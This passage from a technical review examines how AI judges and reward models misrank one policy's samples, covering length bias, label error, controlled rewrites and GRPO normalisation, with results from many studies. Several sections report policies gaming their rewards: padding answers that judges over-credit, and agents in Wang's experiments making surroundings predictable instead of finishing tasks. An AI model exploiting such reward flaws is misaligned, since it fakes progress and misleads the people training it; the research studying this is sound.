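Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. The 3,662 pairs whose separate scores tied but whose labels differed are more informative. GPT-5 gave a verdict on 97.9% of these pairs, and 78.5% of its verdicts were right, so it could often distinguish answers that separate scoring had not. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% when the difference in quality was small to 94.1% when it was large.

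The advantage disappeared when the judge had to pick one of four answers after comparing all six pairs.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery from separate scores | Recovery from all six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. To equalise the cost, using only four of the six pairs gave recoveries of 14.5% and 73.2%, still below those from separate scores. Landesberg concludes that forcing a verdict helps only if the verdicts are accurate enough for the task.

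Neither table shows which method is better for training. The best-of-four tests were small, and in one of them GPT-5's separate scores recovered 79.8%, nearly four times what they recovered in the main benchmark. The paper does not explain the difference. In a larger test on 3,741 prompts, by contrast, comparisons recovered more than scores (51.3% against 20.7%), but almost none of those prompts had verdicts for all six pairs. A team that wants to use comparisons would have to test them on groups of the size it plans to use.

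### Labelling only some of the prompts

Expert labels are expensive, so a team may want to label only the prompts on which the judge is likely to be wrong. The gap between the top two scores was little help in choosing them, as its correlation with the improvement that a reference label would bring was just 0.01. The gap was nearly always zero, and on some prompts where the top score was clearly ahead, the judge was wrong.

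Two other signals were more useful, each with a correlation of 0.26: the standard deviation of the five repeat scores, and the width of a 95% interval that the judge gave along with its score. When the choice could be corrected on a quarter of the prompts, picking those prompts by interval width achieved 26% of the best possible advantage over picking them at random. The intervals were too narrow, containing the reference value only 74% of the time.

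Labelling a random subset works well if the aim is only to estimate recovery. Landesberg used a doubly robust estimator, which predicts the results for unlabelled prompts and uses the labelled ones to correct the predictions.

| Share of prompts labelled | Estimated recovery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.0% | 18.8% to 23.2% |
| 50% | 20.0% | 17.0% to 23.0% |
| 25% | 22.2% | 18.1% to 26.2% |
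| 10% | 23.2% | 17.3% to 29.1% |

Concentrating the labels on prompts with close scores gave a noisier estimate than labelling prompts at random. The variance was 1.2 times as high when the budget covered a quarter of the prompts, and twice as high when it covered half.

### When the labels disagree

Errors in the labels also limit an audit, and they affect the within-prompt correlation more than the global one. Suppose random error made up a fifth of the within-prompt variance in Landesberg's labels. That error would be only about 4% of the total variance, so a perfect judge's correlation with the labels could reach 0.98 globally but only 0.89 within prompts. Correcting for it would raise GPT-5's within-prompt correlation from 0.27 to 0.30. Label error would have to be much larger than this to explain the whole gap between the global and within-prompt correlations.

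For open-ended requests, people may also disagree about which answer is better. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human ratings and preferences on answers to such requests, with 25 people judging each item. They report that language models, reward models and AI judges match human ratings less well when answers are of similar overall quality and annotators disagree about them.

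Range restriction may explain part of this, but disagreement among annotators is a separate problem. If individual ratings of an answer have a standard deviation of one point, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.2 points, which could be as large as the real differences among one policy's samples. Even a large panel may then rank those samples unreliably. A judge that disagrees with the panel's ranking is not necessarily wrong, because its scores may match the preferences of some annotators and not others.

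The same study suggests that these close cases are common in creative work. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity in meaning above 0.8, whereas answers to different requests typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers with similar content can still differ in quality, since one wrong detail can spoil an answer. But a judge has fewer differences to assess on these requests than on maths problems, where Wang found that a model's repeated attempts often differ in correctness.

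### Earlier benchmarks with close answers

Researchers had recognised before 2026 that judges need testing on answers that are hard to tell apart. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built 350 pairs from GPT-4o's answers to difficult questions on general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. Both answers come from the same model and so have a consistent style, which prevents a judge from relying on recognising a stronger model's writing or favouring its own model's answers.

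Tan and colleagues showed every pair to the judge in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as errors. Under this rule, a judge that flipped a coin would score 25%, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. They report that many strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than random guessing. GPT-4o may have been at a particular disadvantage, because the pairs come from questions that it could not answer reliably. The pairs are also harder than typical training samples in one respect, since the builders chose questions that a strong model often gets wrong.

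*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a larger benchmark in two parts. The first contains 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 models, with votes from Chatbot Arena users, and includes a subset of pairs with similar answers.

| Judge | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy on similar responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 67.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.3% | 67.1% |
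| Athene-RM-70B (a reward model) | 66.6% | 65.8% |
| Baseline that favours longer answers | 59.8% | 61.3% |

The accuracies hardly differ, which seems to contradict the idea that judges struggle with close answers. However, the paper does not define "similar". Two answers can resemble each other in wording or length and still differ in quality, and the two answers in each pair come from different models. The last row, which is more informative, shows that on similar responses GPT-4o was only six points more accurate than a rule based on length.

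The second part of the benchmark is closer to training. It has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers from the same model, and a program or answer key to check them. When judges compared a correct answer with an incorrect one, Athene-RM-70B was right 69% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 68%. Accuracy differed widely between tasks. Claude was right on 86% of pairs in maths but only 54% in coding.

Same-model pairs were therefore no harder on average than pairs from different models. This makes sense because a correct and an incorrect answer differ as much as two answers can on a right-or-wrong scale. Landesberg audited 512 of these maths problems and found that 70% of the variance in correctness was within prompts, compared with 19% for the labels in the Chatbot Arena data. The global correlation was 0.38, not far above the within-prompt correlation of 0.30, because there was less variation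 between prompts to inflate it. Recovery was 30%.

Some reward models chose worse answers when they had more to choose from. Frick and colleagues had InternLM2-7B-Reward pick the best answer from larger and larger sets written by Claude 3 Haiku. Averaged over five benchmarks, the share of correct choices peaked at 56.5%, then fell to 46.2% when the set had 32 answers. Rare but large errors in the reward model's scores would produce this pattern.

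### Ranking models well and training them badly

Frick and colleagues also checked which test results predicted success in training. They had nine reward models score 16 answers by Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts. They used each reward model's rankings to pair better answers with worse ones, then trained a separate copy of Llama on each set of pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely. Chatbot Arena users then compared the resulting models without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes.

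A reward model's accuracy on individual pairs was the best predictor of these votes, while its accuracy at ranking the 20 models in the benchmark had almost no correlation with them.

| Reward model | Rank correlation across 20 models | Accuracy on individual pairs | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.95 | 56.6% | 1173 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.93 | 66.6% | 1216 |
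| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.76 | 62.1% | 1204 |

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 models better than any other reward model in the benchmark but had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs. Llama scored 1178 before training on Skywork's choices and 1173 after. InternLM2-7B-Reward was much worse at ranking models, but training on its choices raised Llama's score from 1178 to 1204.

The experiment was small, with nine reward models, one base model and one training method. The pairs in the accuracy test also came from different models, so the test does not isolate how well a reward model ranks samples from a single policy. Still, the experiment provides direct evidence from human votes that a reward model can rank models almost perfectly even when its choices give a policy no useful training signal.

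## Measuring a bias on the scale of one policy's own samples

Studies of judges usually report a bias as an average, such as the extra points per 100 words or the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer. A training team can't tell from either figure alone how often the bias will make the judge misrank samples from the team's policy, because that also depends on how much the samples differ in length and quality.

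### The bias-to-spread ratio

The team can combine these quantities into one number:

bias-to-spread ratio = score change per unit of the feature × within-prompt SD of the feature ÷ within-prompt quality spread

The score change here includes only the feature bias. In the earlier selection example, the bias was 0.2 points per 100 words, the length SD was 150 words and the quality SD was 0.2 points, so the ratio is 0.2 × 1.5 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5. A one-SD change in length therefore moves that judge's score 1.5 times as much as a one-SD change in quality.

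If the feature is unrelated to quality and the judge has no noise, the selection formulas reduce to:

chance of the right order = 1 − arctan(ratio) ÷ π

The arctangent is in radians. A ratio of 0.25 gives 92%, 0.5 gives 85%, 1 gives 75% and 2 gives 65%. The next table applies the same length bias to three invented sets of answers.

| Answers compared | SD of length | SD of length bias | SD of quality | Ratio | Chance of the right order |
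|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of different models | 50 words | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 97% |
| Samples from a policy whose answers vary in length | 150 words | 0.30 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 69% |
| Samples from a policy that keeps to about 200 words | 10 words | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 97% |

The length bias is negligible when comparing the models, but among the first policy's samples it is larger than the differences in quality. The second policy's samples differ no more in quality than the first's, but the bias hardly affects their order because they are so similar in length. This would change if the policy began writing answers that varied more in length.

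Both SDs in the ratio must measure variation among responses to the same prompt. Across a whole dataset, response lengths vary mostly because some prompts ask for an essay and others for a single fact.

The quality spread must also be in the judge's units and exclude label error. If true quality and the errors in the reference labels each have an SD of 0.2, the labels have an SD of 0.28, and a team that used this figure would calculate a ratio of 1.1 instead of 1.5. Noisy labels therefore make a judge look safer than it is. To correct for this, the team can collect two independent labels for some samples, estimate the error variance from their disagreement, and subtract it from the variance of the labels.

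For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as a closing summary, the SD is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of samples that have it. The SD is 0.5 when half the samples have a summary and 0.14 when 2% do. The earlier example of the three-point phrase showed that a rare feature's low SD is only partly reassuring.

### Estimating the bias from labelled samples

One way to estimate the score change is to use reference labels on the policy's own samples. The team subtracts each label from the judge's score, subtracts each prompt's mean from both this difference and the feature, and fits a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the estimated bias.

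In the opening example, the judge scored Model A's three answers to the easy prompt 6, 7 and 11 points above their true quality, and the answers were 200, 300 and 700 words long. Subtracting each set's mean leaves −2, −1 and +3 points, and −200, −100 and +300 words. The slope is the sum of the products divided by the sum of the squared length differences, or 1,400 ÷ 140,000 = 0.01 points per word. This equals the example's bias of one point per 100 words.

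The labels are essential here because regressing the scores on length without them would give 0.29 points per 100 words on the easy prompt, where the longest answer was the worst, and 3 points per 100 words on the hard prompt, where the longest was the best.

Random label errors unrelated to length do not shift the slope, but they make it less precise. With the label error above and the judge noise from the selection example, 100 prompts with four samples each would give a standard error of about 0.015 for the bias of 0.30 points per SD of length.

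Errors that do vary with length are more serious. If the raters also gave long answers unearned credit, but half as much as the judge did, the regression would measure only half of the judge's bias. Labels that leave out part of quality inflate the estimate instead. If they record only whether an answer is correct, and longer answers also explain more, the credit the judge rightly gives for the explanation counts as length bias.

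Other features can also add to the slope. Longer answers may contain more headings or citations, so a judge that rewards citations will appear to reward length. This hardly matters for ranking the current samples, because the combined effect changes their order, but it does matter if the policy later adds words without adding citations.

The subtraction also assumes that the judge's score rises by one point for each point on the label's scale. Suppose an unbiased judge's score rises by only half a point, and length and quality have a correlation of 0.5. The regression would then yield a false penalty of 0.05 points per SD of length.

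A team can avoid this assumption by regressing the score on the label and the feature together, but label error then shifts the result. In the same example, if the judge is unbiased and uses the label's scale, but half the variance in the labels is error, the judge would appear to give a bonus of 0.06 points per SD of length. This happens because the label accounts for only part of the difference in quality, and length helps predict the rest. The false bias would give a ratio of almost 0.3. Independent second labels help here too, because they let the team correct for the error.

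### Controlled rewrites

A team can change the feature and see how the score changes, instead of relying on natural differences between samples. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (a different Zheng from the lead author of *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*). They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%. The test shows whether a judge rewards this type of padding, but it doesn't measure how many points the judge adds per word.

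Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, developed a general method for reward models. It estimates how much the score would change, on average, if an answer gained a feature and stayed the same in every other way. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the answers into those that have the feature and those that lack it. For length, a threshold separates long answers from short ones.
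2. Have a language model rewrite each answer into the opposite state, with an instruction to change nothing else. A long answer becomes short, and a short one becomes long.
3. Have the model rewrite the result back into the original state.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the version without the feature from the score of the version with it.
5. Average these differences. The answers that had the feature at first and those that lacked it can also have separate averages.

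The second rewrite is necessary because language models change more than the instruction asks. GPT-4o, which Reber and colleagues used, nearly always corrected typing errors too. Comparing the original answer with a single rewrite would therefore measure the combined effect of the feature and the corrections. The first and second rewrites both have the corrections, so comparing them cancels that effect.

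One of the published examples is a short, uncapitalised answer about the controls of shooting games. The reward model ArmoRM gave it 0.117. GPT-4o then rewrote the answer to be longer, which scored 0.155, and shortened that version again, which scored 0.147. The two rewrites differ by only 0.007, so most of the 0.038 gain from the first rewrite came from tidier writing rather than length.

Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen length examples from this dataset, ELI5. The average effect of length in these examples is 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but the full dataset also gave very different results for the two methods.

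The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the unintended changes follow the same distribution in both directions, and that their effect on the reward model's score does not depend on the feature under study. Length can easily violate the first assumption, because a model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one.

Some features, such as sentiment, are even harder to isolate. In one test, GPT-4o rewrote an answer about what a criminal justice degree prepares people to do so that it described what the degree leaves them unable to do. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the answer positive again. The low score may reflect a wrong answer more than a negative tone.

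Reber and colleagues tested the method where they could predict the result, using a sentiment classifier as the reward model and about 9,000 film reviews as the answers. Making a review longer should not make it more positive, so the true length effect should be close to zero. They resampled the reviews so that between 50% and 100% of the positive ones were long. The ordinary comparison of long and short reviews gave a larger length effect as this share rose, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero. In a similar test, ArmoRM's estimated preference for helpful answers stayed nearly constant as the researchers made helpful answers more complex on average.

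On real reward models, the ordinary comparison overstated the length bias of FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. A modified version of that model from *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) had less length bias but penalised complexity. ArmoRM showed little length bias and no complexity penalty.

Park and colleagues trained their version partly on attractive but wrong answers paired with plainer correct ones. In their own hand-made tests, this training raised the number of length cases it judged correctly from 7 to 14 out of 17. On cases in which the wrong answer repeated familiar knowledge instead of following the instruction, the number fell from 11 to 7 out of 12. The cases are few, but together with the complexity penalty they suggest that correcting one bias can introduce another. A team that changes its judge should therefore measure the other features again.

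A rewrite effect needs two adjustments before it can go into the ratio. The first is to subtract any real improvement in quality. Suppose a team rewrites its policy's samples, and the longer versions average 120 more words and score 0.30 points higher with the judge. If raters who compare the same versions find the longer ones better by 0.06 points, the bias is the remaining 0.24 points per 120 words, or 0.2 points per 100 words.

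The other adjustment is for scale, because Reber and colleagues report effects as Cohen's d, a difference divided by a standard deviation (SD) of the scores. If the scores in the dataset have an SD of 1 point and the policy's samples have a quality SD of 0.2 points, a seemingly small effect of 0.1 equals 0.1 points, or half an SD of the policy's quality.

Rewriting is cheap compared with expert labels. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues about $60. Someone still has to read a sample of the results, because GPT-4o sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it. GPT-4o also did not see the original prompt, which matters little for length but could matter for a feature such as helpfulness.

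### Answers of nearly equal quality

For *PRIMEAPE* (2026), Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues collected 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Annotators compared each pair on overall quality and four narrower criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness, and could call a tie. Twelve AI judges then compared the same pairs in both orders.

When the annotators called a tie and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer answer in 68.7% of cases on average, compared with about half for a judge unaffected by length. The figure ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish, and was 69.5% for overall quality. If differences in length and in the judge's preference follow normal distributions, 68.7% implies a correlation of about 0.55 between them. Length and whatever correlates with it would then explain roughly 31% of the variance in the judge's preferences between tied answers.

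Some of this may be legitimate. Only one annotator labelled each pair, so the longer answer can be slightly better even in a pair labelled a tie. The two answers also came from different models, and a judge may have favoured the style of the model that wrote more. Pairs from a single model, like those in JudgeBench, would reduce this problem.

Across all pairs, not only the tied ones, the judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and the annotators 60.2%. The gap depended on how much the lengths differed. For overall quality, the judges chose the longer answer 0.2 percentage points less often than the annotators when the lengths differed by under 25%, and 9.1 points more often when one answer was at least twice as long.

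Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 with a judge they fine-tuned from LLaMA-3-8B. They tested it on LLMBar, a benchmark that measures whether judges detect answers that don't follow instructions. The judge's accuracy fell noticeably when the bad answer was more than twice as long as the good one.

However, a factor of two is not a safe limit for one policy's samples. In LLMBar one answer is clearly wrong, so only a large length bonus would overturn the correct verdict. If a judge adds 0.2 points per 100 words, the worse answer needs 500 extra words to offset a quality difference of one point, but only 100 to offset a difference of 0.2.

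The near-zero gap for similar lengths in *PRIMEAPE* does not rule out a bias either. For a 200-word answer, a difference of under 25% is at most a few dozen words. A bias proportional to the number of words would then have only a small effect, perhaps too small to detect.

The bias also varied between judges and between languages. Averaged over criteria and languages, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 11.3 points more often than the annotators, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 2.8 points more often. GPT-5 chose it 4.4 points less often in English and 12.4 points more often in Spanish. The Spanish set has only 86 pairs and different answering models, so language may not be the cause. Still, a team that trains on Spanish prompts can't rely on an English estimate.

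A second judge is also not a safe substitute for human labels, because judges tend to share errors. The five best judges agreed with one another more than with the annotators. When one of them was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 38%.

In a 2023 study, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 first-turn questions in MT-Bench twice at a temperature of 0.7, then showed each pair of answers to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first on 75.0% of the pairs.

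They also had GPT-4 compare GPT-3.5's answers with those of other models.

| Pair judged by GPT-4 | Consistent | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-3.5 samples | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 | 67.5% | 23.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B | 73.8% | 23.8% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The position bias nearly disappeared when one model was much weaker, even with the same judge and instructions. Two similar models were almost as hard to separate as two samples from one model. Verdicts were also more consistent on maths and coding questions (86%) than on humanities questions (36%), where it is less often the case that only one answer contains a clear mistake.

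A team that used GPT-4 to judge pairs of GPT-3.5 samples in both orders, and treated inconsistent verdicts as ties, would have had no ranking for about a third of the pairs. Newer judges are more consistent. In *PRIMEAPE*, Claude Sonnet 4 kept 87.4% of its verdicts when the order changed, although the answers it compared came from different models.

### When the policy starts to vary the feature

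A low ratio at the start of training can give false confidence. The policy in the earlier table that keeps to about 200 words has a ratio of 0.1. Suppose one of its samples repeats its main points at the end, adding 200 words but no quality. The judge gives it 0.4 extra points, or two SDs of quality. With the judge noise from the selection example, such a sample would beat three ordinary ones about 70% of the time, compared with 25% if the choice were random.

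Training then makes this kind of ending more common. Once half the samples have it, the length SD is about 100 words and the ratio has risen from 0.1 to 1, although the judge has not changed. Features that are easy to produce, such as repeating the main points, are the most likely to spread, because improving the substance of an answer may require knowledge or reasoning that the policy lacks.

If nearly every sample eventually has the ending, the lengths become similar again and the ratio falls back to about 0.1. An audit would then find that the judge ranks the samples well, even though the bias has made nearly every answer 200 words longer. To notice this, the team has to track the average length as well as its spread.

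A policy that barely varies a feature also provides little information about the judge's bias. With a length SD of 10 words, the earlier regression on 100 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.15 points per 100 words. For a true bias of 0.2, the 95% interval would typically run from about −0.1 to 0.5. Even a precise slope would describe only answers of roughly 200 words, and the judge might react differently to answers of 400 words.

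Controlled rewrites can cover lengths the policy does not yet produce. A team can lengthen the same answers by 50, 200 and 500 words and have both the judge and human raters score each version. Comparing the scores shows where the judge keeps giving extra credit after the answers have stopped improving. The team also has to choose which features to test. Park and colleagues looked for candidates by reading cases in which judges had chosen the wrong answer. They found that, besides length, judges often gave too much credit for specific details, such as figures and citations of authorities, which a policy can also learn to add.

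## What training experiments show

The calculations so far predict that judge errors matter most when one policy's samples are close in quality. Several groups have tested parts of this prediction by training policies with different rewards. Most trained small open models with GRPO and used another AI judge for the final evaluation, whose biases affect the results.

### Why a correct ranking may not be enough

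Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores. If the best of four answers scores 0.51 and the others score 0.50, selection works as well as it would if the gap were a full point. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO change the probability of each answer in proportion to its advantage, so the size of the gaps can also matter.

Accurate ranking is enough for best-of-n, but *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy learns slowly if the reward model's scores barely vary among that policy's answers, even when the ranking is perfect. A less accurate reward model whose scores vary more can therefore train a better policy in the same number of steps. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that trains one policy well may train another badly.

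Suppose a policy writes a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise. The slope of its average reward, with respect to the log-odds of writing the good answer, is ½ × ½ × the gap between the two scores. A gap of 1 gives a slope of 0.25, and a gap of 0.01 gives 0.0025. Multiplying every score by 100 would fix this case, but no single multiplier helps if the judge's scores separate good answers from bad ones clearly on some prompts and hardly at all on others. GRPO rescales each prompt separately by dividing by the group's SD, but this enlarges the judge's errors along with the differences in quality.

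Low within-prompt variance makes learning slow, but high variance does not ensure that the policy learns the right thing, because feature bias and judge noise also add variance. Razin and colleagues' result therefore does not imply that a team should pick the judge with the most within-prompt variance. In the earlier selection example, doubling the length bias would raise the SD of the scores from 0.40 to 0.66. After GRPO divides by the SD, the expected advantage of an answer one SD better than average would fall from 0.50 to 0.30, while that of an answer one SD longer would rise from 0.75 to 0.91.

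### Removing the division by the standard deviation

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested training without the division in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. (This Li is not the lead author of *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*.) They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, with eight samples per prompt and the reward model Athene-RM-8B as the judge.

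They mainly studied DARLING, which multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers in the group that differ from it in meaning. A trained classifier identifies which answers mean the same thing. For comparison, they trained policies on quality alone and on quality multiplied by a measure of unusual wording. They tested all three rewards with and without the division. GPT-4o judged the win rates in the table, and the last column shows how many answers differ in meaning when the policy answers the same prompt repeatedly.

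| Reward | Division by SD | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate, creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality | No | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × unusual wording | Yes | 48.5% | 65.3% | 2.79 |
| Quality × unusual wording | No | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | Yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
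| Quality × different meaning | No | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Removing the division improved every result except the Arena-Hard score, which fell by 0.9 points. That is well within the benchmark's margin of error of three to four points.

Li and colleagues explain the gains by treating each reward as true quality plus noise, which the division amplifies when the answers to a prompt are almost equally good. A reward model gives the same answer practically the same score every time, so most of this "noise" is stable error, such as feature biases and misjudgements of particular answers, rather than judge noise in the sense used so far.

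Removing the division also changes the average size of the updates, which can itself help or harm training, so the experiment does not prove that this explanation accounts for the whole gain. Dividing every group by the SD of the whole batch would separate the two effects, because it would keep the updates at a similar average size without enlarging the small differences.

Li and colleagues also trained models on maths problems, where a program gave exact rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They found that dividing by the SD neither helped nor harmed. This fits the earlier calculation that the division can't change a group's weight much when rewards are 0 or 1.

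### A small bonus that took over training

The division can do much more damage when a group's main reward does not vary at all. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found an extreme case while training agents, which are models that act over many steps. (This Wang wrote neither *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* nor *RAGEN-2*.) The agents were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and one environment was ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. A program rather than an AI judge gave 10 points for completing the task and 0 for failing.

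The program also gave a bonus for predicting what the agent would observe next. At each step, the bonus was 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy since the previous step. Over a whole attempt, the bonuses add up to at most 0.1 points, a hundredth of the reward for success, so they look harmless.

If four attempts all fail and earn total bonuses of 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0, their mean is 0.05 and their SD is 0.041, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. Making the bonus ten times smaller would not change these advantages, because GRPO divides by the SD, which would also be ten times smaller. If one of the four attempts had succeeded, its 10 points would have been so much larger than the bonuses that they would hardly have affected the advantages. Wang's software pools the individual steps of all the attempts in a group, which allows even larger advantages, but the size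 of the bonus still cancels.

In Wang's experiments, all eleven runs that kept both the bonus and the ordinary division throughout collapsed. On ALFWorld, prediction accuracy rose to nearly 100% while task success fell to about zero, because the policy had learned to make its surroundings predictable instead of completing the task. Bonus sizes of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all led to final success rates of 0% or 1%. With only the division removed, the policy performed about as well as one trained without the bonus.

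Wang infers that the bonus accounted for most of the variance in the failed groups, but did not log the bonus's share. The attempts also differed in their penalties for invalid actions, which were about as large as the bonus. The inference is still reasonable, because runs with the same penalties and no bonus did not collapse, and the collapsed policies had become very good at prediction.

A program checked every prediction against what happened, so the bonus was free of noise and would have had perfect reliability in a repeat-scoring test. Wang also tried random noise with the same variance as the bonus, and concludes that variance can cause a collapse only if the policy can earn more of the reward by changing its behaviour. This condition holds for length bias but not for judge noise.

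Even without the division, the prediction bonus never measurably improved on training without it.

### Choosing and combining judges

The remaining question is how much the judge itself changes the result. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, with five different judges, keeping the prompts, rubrics and training method the same. The judges scored each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that question.

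On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the five trained policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult multiple-choice science questions, they scored between 0.345 and 0.406. DeepSeek-V3.1 was one of the two best judges for medicine and the worst for science, so a team cannot safely choose a judge for one subject based on its results in another.

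Liu and colleagues then trained with pairs of judges. Simply averaging two judges' ratings did not beat the best of the five single judges on either test, so they added two refinements:

- **Weighting by confidence.** The judge's output probabilities for the ratings 1 to 5 give an expected rating and a variance. The weight of each judge is 1 ÷ (1 + variance).
- **Dropping disputed answers.** If the judges' ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale, the software replaces that answer's reward with the mean of the undisputed answers in its group. The answer's advantage is then zero.

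Suppose one judge has an expected rating of 4 with a variance of 0.25, and the other has an expected rating of 2 with a variance of 1. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.5, which gives a combined rating of 3.23. But the two ratings differ by half the scale, which exceeds Liu and colleagues' 30% limit for medicine, so this answer would not affect training.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
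|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.360 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.345 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.400 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 | 0.412 |

The combination of both refinements had the highest score on each test. On GPQA Diamond, its lead of 0.006 over the best single judge (0.406) was not statistically significant across five training runs. Its HealthBench lead of 0.025 looks more convincing, and the 95% intervals do not overlap, but those intervals come from resampling the test questions and leave out variation between training runs.

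The search for the best limit on disagreement suggests that this variation may be large. On 1,000 HealthBench questions, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 when training kept every answer, 0.273 when it dropped 2% of them, 0.330 when it dropped 5% and 0.301 when it dropped 9%. Chance probably plays a considerable part, since there is no obvious reason why dropping 2% would lower the score but dropping 5% would raise it. Liu and colleagues chose the limit for medicine using some of the questions from the same benchmark, which favours the chosen setting in the final comparison. For science they used separate questions.

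The weighting can distort how samples are ranked. If the weights vary from sample to sample, the judges' offsets no longer cancel within a group, because an answer gets a higher score when the more lenient judge is more confident about it. A difference in leniency can also make two judges appear to disagree when they rank the samples identically. Subtracting each judge's group mean before combining the scores would avoid both problems.

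Neither refinement removes a bias that the judges share. If both judges give a long answer the same unearned credit for length, they agree and the answer stays in training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that dropping disputed answers can also discard cases in which one judge correctly spotted a safety problem that the other missed. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the HealthBench grader, so a bias shared by training and evaluation could also go unnoticed. When GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a different developer, regraded the answers, the combined method still came first.

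Several of the single judges made the policy write much longer answers. On the 1,000 HealthBench questions, the average answer had 1,610 characters before training and 3,869 after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Adding a length penalty to the reward cut this to 1,815 characters, and the HealthBench score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. Part of that gain may come from the test, which cut off answers at 1,024 tokens and so penalised long ones.

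### Reducing the bias in one reward model

A cleaner test of bias is to change the reward model as little as possible, then train with both the original and the edited version. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edited only the reward head of a 7-billion-parameter reward model based on Mistral. The reward head is the final layer, which turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a single score.

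For each feature, such as length, confidence or flattery of the user, the method works in three steps:

1. Find the direction in the model's internal description that varies with the feature. Natural differences between answers and controlled rewrites, such as longer and shorter versions, both help to identify it.
2. Subtract some of the reward head's weight along that direction, so that the feature affects the score less.
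3. Choose how much to subtract by looking for the largest change in scores that keeps the loss of accuracy on held-out preference pairs within a fixed limit.

The method then ranks the features by their influence on the scores in a new dataset and combines up to four edits. It needs no preference labels for that dataset.

The original reward model was badly biased. On a test set in which style conflicts with human preference, it chose the preferred answer 20.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. After editing, it chose correctly 56.1% of the time. Liu and colleagues then used each version to train two policies with GRPO. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the policies' answers from 1 to 10 and also measured unnecessary wordiness and flattery.

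| Policy | Reward model | Quality | Wordiness | Flattery | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
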